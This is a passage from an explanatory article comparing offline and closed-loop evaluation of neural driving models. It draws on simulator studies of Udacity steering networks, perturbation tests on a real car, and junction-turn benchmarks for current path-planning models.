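| Simulator with shifted camera images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulator with generated images | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The network trained only on recordings had the lowest offline error but drove worst in the simulator. Goff and colleagues then released the other two in openpilot, and over about two months 500 users had the system engaged for roughly half the distance they drove. The paper reports no road results for the network trained only on recordings, so all three can be compared only in the simulator.

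An average can also hide a single large error. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks with similar offline errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials. On the recording, the first network's steering had differed visibly in only one turn, where it made a large mistake.

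A large offline error can also be harmless when there is more than one safe path through a bend. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the structural reasons why offline and closed-loop scores differ.

### Udacity networks in a simulator

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They ran two steering networks from the Udacity challenge, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator that models the physics of the car. Their larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), added the network Komanda and used 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather, traffic and buildings.

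For the offline test, the simulator produced a sequence of images with the correct steering angle for each, and the network's predictions had no effect on the car. A network passed if its average absolute error was below 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre. The table shows how many scenarios in the larger study had each combination of offline and closed-loop results.

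| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

The tests disagreed in 152 of 270 cases, and the offline test was more optimistic in 150 of them. The two exceptions were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had stayed within the limit only because the road was short. In the first study, the tests disagreed in 39 of 100 cases, and the offline test was more optimistic in all 39. In one of these scenarios, the error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre.

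Some of this optimism comes from the 2.5-degree limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to its lane. But if the front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to one side, the car follows a curve and, by the formula above, moves 3.9 metres sideways. A constant error of only about 0.6 degrees to one side is enough to move it one metre. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving their limit changes the counts, but offline testing remains more optimistic than online testing.

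They conclude that large offline errors always led to safety violations, but their table shows this in 74 of 76 cases (97%). An offline failure was still strong evidence of a closed-loop failure. Passing offline was little evidence of safety, because the car also left its permitted zone in 77% of the cases that passed, compared with 83% of all cases.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough. Their algorithm searched scenario settings, such as road shape and weather, for rules that predict whether the two tests agree. The best rule for agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, and was right only 71% of the time. Disagreement was sometimes easier to predict, as with Autumn on curved roads, where the two tests disagreed in 95% of cases. The rules differed between networks, so a tester can't apply them to a new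 one.

### Altered sensor data in a real car

Most closed-loop tests use simulators for safety reasons. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) instead altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h on a public street. The street is 450 metres long and has three curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

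They tested two systems. One is a small steering network modelled on DAVE-2, which dates from 2016. The other finds obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them. Lambertenghi and colleagues used 41 alterations for the camera and 31 for the lidar, in three stages:

1. *On recordings*: They altered 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans from one drive and measured how much each system's output changed.
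2. *On the car's hardware*: They replayed recordings on the car's computer and timed each alteration. An alteration had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per lidar scan.
3. *In the moving car*: They applied the alterations that were fast enough, starting at the highest severity and reducing it after each failure.

The time limit ruled out five camera alterations, including artificial fog and rain. Adding fog took 288 milliseconds per image, and one snow simulation for lidar took about 36 seconds per scan. The road tests therefore don't measure the effect of artificial fog or rain on the camera, although fog and rain are among the conditions that matter most to a driver.

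The table compares some of the camera results. The MSE is an average over the five severities.

| Alteration | MSE on the recording | Result in the car at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout (parts of the image missing) | 1.62 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route |
| Histogram equalisation (rebalanced brightness) | 0.65 | Completed the route with very unsteady steering |
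| Darkening | 0.56 | Turned too little in a bend |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |

The errors appear to be in radians of steering-wheel rotation. If so, the high-pass filter's MSE of 0.10 means a typical change of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, or roughly one degree at the front wheels of an ordinary car. For raindrops, the typical steering-wheel change is about 51 degrees. Yet the car crashed with the high-pass filter, while raindrops did not stop it.

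Despite such cases, testing on the recordings did identify the most disruptive alterations. Six of the camera alterations tested in the car had an average MSE above 1, and all six made the car fail at the highest severity. Nine of the other 30 also did. As in the simulator study, a large offline error reliably predicted failure, but failures also occurred when the error was small.

Across all camera settings, the rank correlation between offline MSE and failure in the car was 0.56. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst settings on the recording were among the five worst in the car. That comparison means little because there were 119 runs in the car, or about one per setting, so each setting's failure rate is either 0% or 100% and dozens tie for the worst.

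The lidar system's detection losses on recorded data also did not predict how the car drove. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections on the recording, but the car completed its route. Adding random noise around individual objects removed only about 6%, yet the car collided at all three severities. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw the system briefly lose parked vehicles and then detect them again. A gap of a few frames hardly affects an average, but it can be long enough for the planner to steer into an undetected car.

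### Real mud, raindrops and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the steering network, adding one altered copy of every training image with a randomly chosen alteration and severity. They drove the full street three times in each of several real conditions.

| Condition | Runs completed by the original network | Runs completed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
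| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Under the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of twelve runs and the fine-tuned network completed all twelve. Three runs per condition is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Part of the gain may come from more training, since the fine-tuned network also kept slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions. The study had no third network with the same amount of further training on unaltered images to test this.

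The improvement contrasts with the camera experiment of Baek and colleagues, where software augmentation did not raise accuracy on real photographs. The task here was narrower because the steering network had learned from 150 drives on the same street and only had to recognise a familiar road through mud or glare.

The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but failed in all three runs with real ones. The test with real raindrops covered the full street and the artificial one a shorter section, so the raindrops may not be the only cause. Still, an engineer who relied on the artificial test would have approved a network that failed with real raindrops, even though the artificial test was also run in a moving car.

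The study covers one car on one street, and its steering network is far smaller than the driving models of 2026. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured offline error by comparing each prediction with the network's own output on the unaltered image, not with a human driver's steering. An error of 0.80 therefore means that raindrops change the output a great deal, but not that they make it worse. If the network already steered badly on some frames, the change could improve its steering there. This may explain part of the mismatch with the road results. A repeat of the study could check this by also recording a human driver's steering.

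### Current models at a junction

Developers compare current path-planning models mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes. It checks whether each plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, but the car never follows the plan to a new position.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can make a turn. Its 269 turns come from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct real streets from recordings and render the view from wherever the model steers the car. The table gives the NAVSIM score out of 100 and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator.

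| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of these models' plans succeeded, under a stricter rule for success than in the simulators. The four models' overall NAVSIM scores were within about three points of each other, and the model with the lowest score passed the most turns on AlpaSim and Odyssey.

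Gao and colleagues traced many of the failures to small errors in the car's direction. For three models, they took 88 turns that the model normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. When they rotated it towards the model's weaker side, 22 turns failed. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to correct the car's current error in direction, typically by less than 2 degrees, which rescued 36 of them. Rotating the plans by the same amount, but randomly to the left or right, rescued only three, so the plans lacked a small correction in the right direction.

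The models also planned worse from positions they had reached themselves. On AlpaSim, garage's plans strayed too far from the human path on 2% to 3% of the frames inside a junction when it planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it drove itself. Gao and colleagues then trained part of openpilot's lane-keeping network to make turns. Training on recordings raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and further training in closed loop raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the network's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on the three simulators. This is good evidence that views missing from the recordings cause part of the gap.

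Simulators are also an imperfect standard. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim, and models tended to do best on the simulator their developers had used. Replacing the controller, the program that turns a planned path into steering, halved the number of turns that the retrained openpilot network passed on Odyssey. A simulator can also differ from the road in how the car responds and in what the sensors show. To examine these differences, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared simulated, mixed and real tests of the same small vehicle.

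### Where offline testing is useful

Offline tests are quick and give the same result every time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to half an hour for one simulated scenario. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that a full closed-loop evaluation in the simulator CARLA takes hours per model, and that the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs.

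A tester can use offline tests to discard bad networks early. In the larger study of Ul Haq and colleagues, a 2.5-degree limit on offline steering error flagged 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures and only two of the 46 successes. The other 150 failures would have appeared only in closed-loop tests.

How well offline results predict closed-loop driving also depends on the offline score used. Wang and colleagues compared published offline and closed-loop results. For seven models, the distance between the planned and the human path had no clear relation to the closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. For eight models with a NAVSIM score, the correlation between that score and the closed-loop score was 0.90. The NAVSIM scores ranged from 83.4, for an early model, to 93.5, so much of this correlation may reflect general progress in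 the models. NAVSIM can evidently separate a weak model from a strong one, but the results for turns show that it is of little use for comparing models with similar scores.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from cautious driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models on NAVSIM but ranked fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect on the score over four seconds, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red phase and run out of time.

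Offline error is more useful for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which offline error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models received more data and computing power. The two may not fall together when the training method changes, as the openpilot networks show. *Lao Siji* (2026), another study that retrained openpilot, found that longer training on recordings gave the lowest path error of the versions compared but added the most failures for which the car was at fault.

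Testers can also make offline tests more informative. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, Codevilla and colleagues found that offline error was more closely related to driving behaviour when they added images from left- and right-facing cameras, and when they used absolute instead of squared error. Based on the drift calculation, testers could average the signed errors over two or three seconds, so that alternating errors cancel out and errors in one direction stand out.

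Offline testing may be enough when the network's output doesn't control the car. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. A wrong warning doesn't change the next image, so its errors can't add up the way steering errors can.
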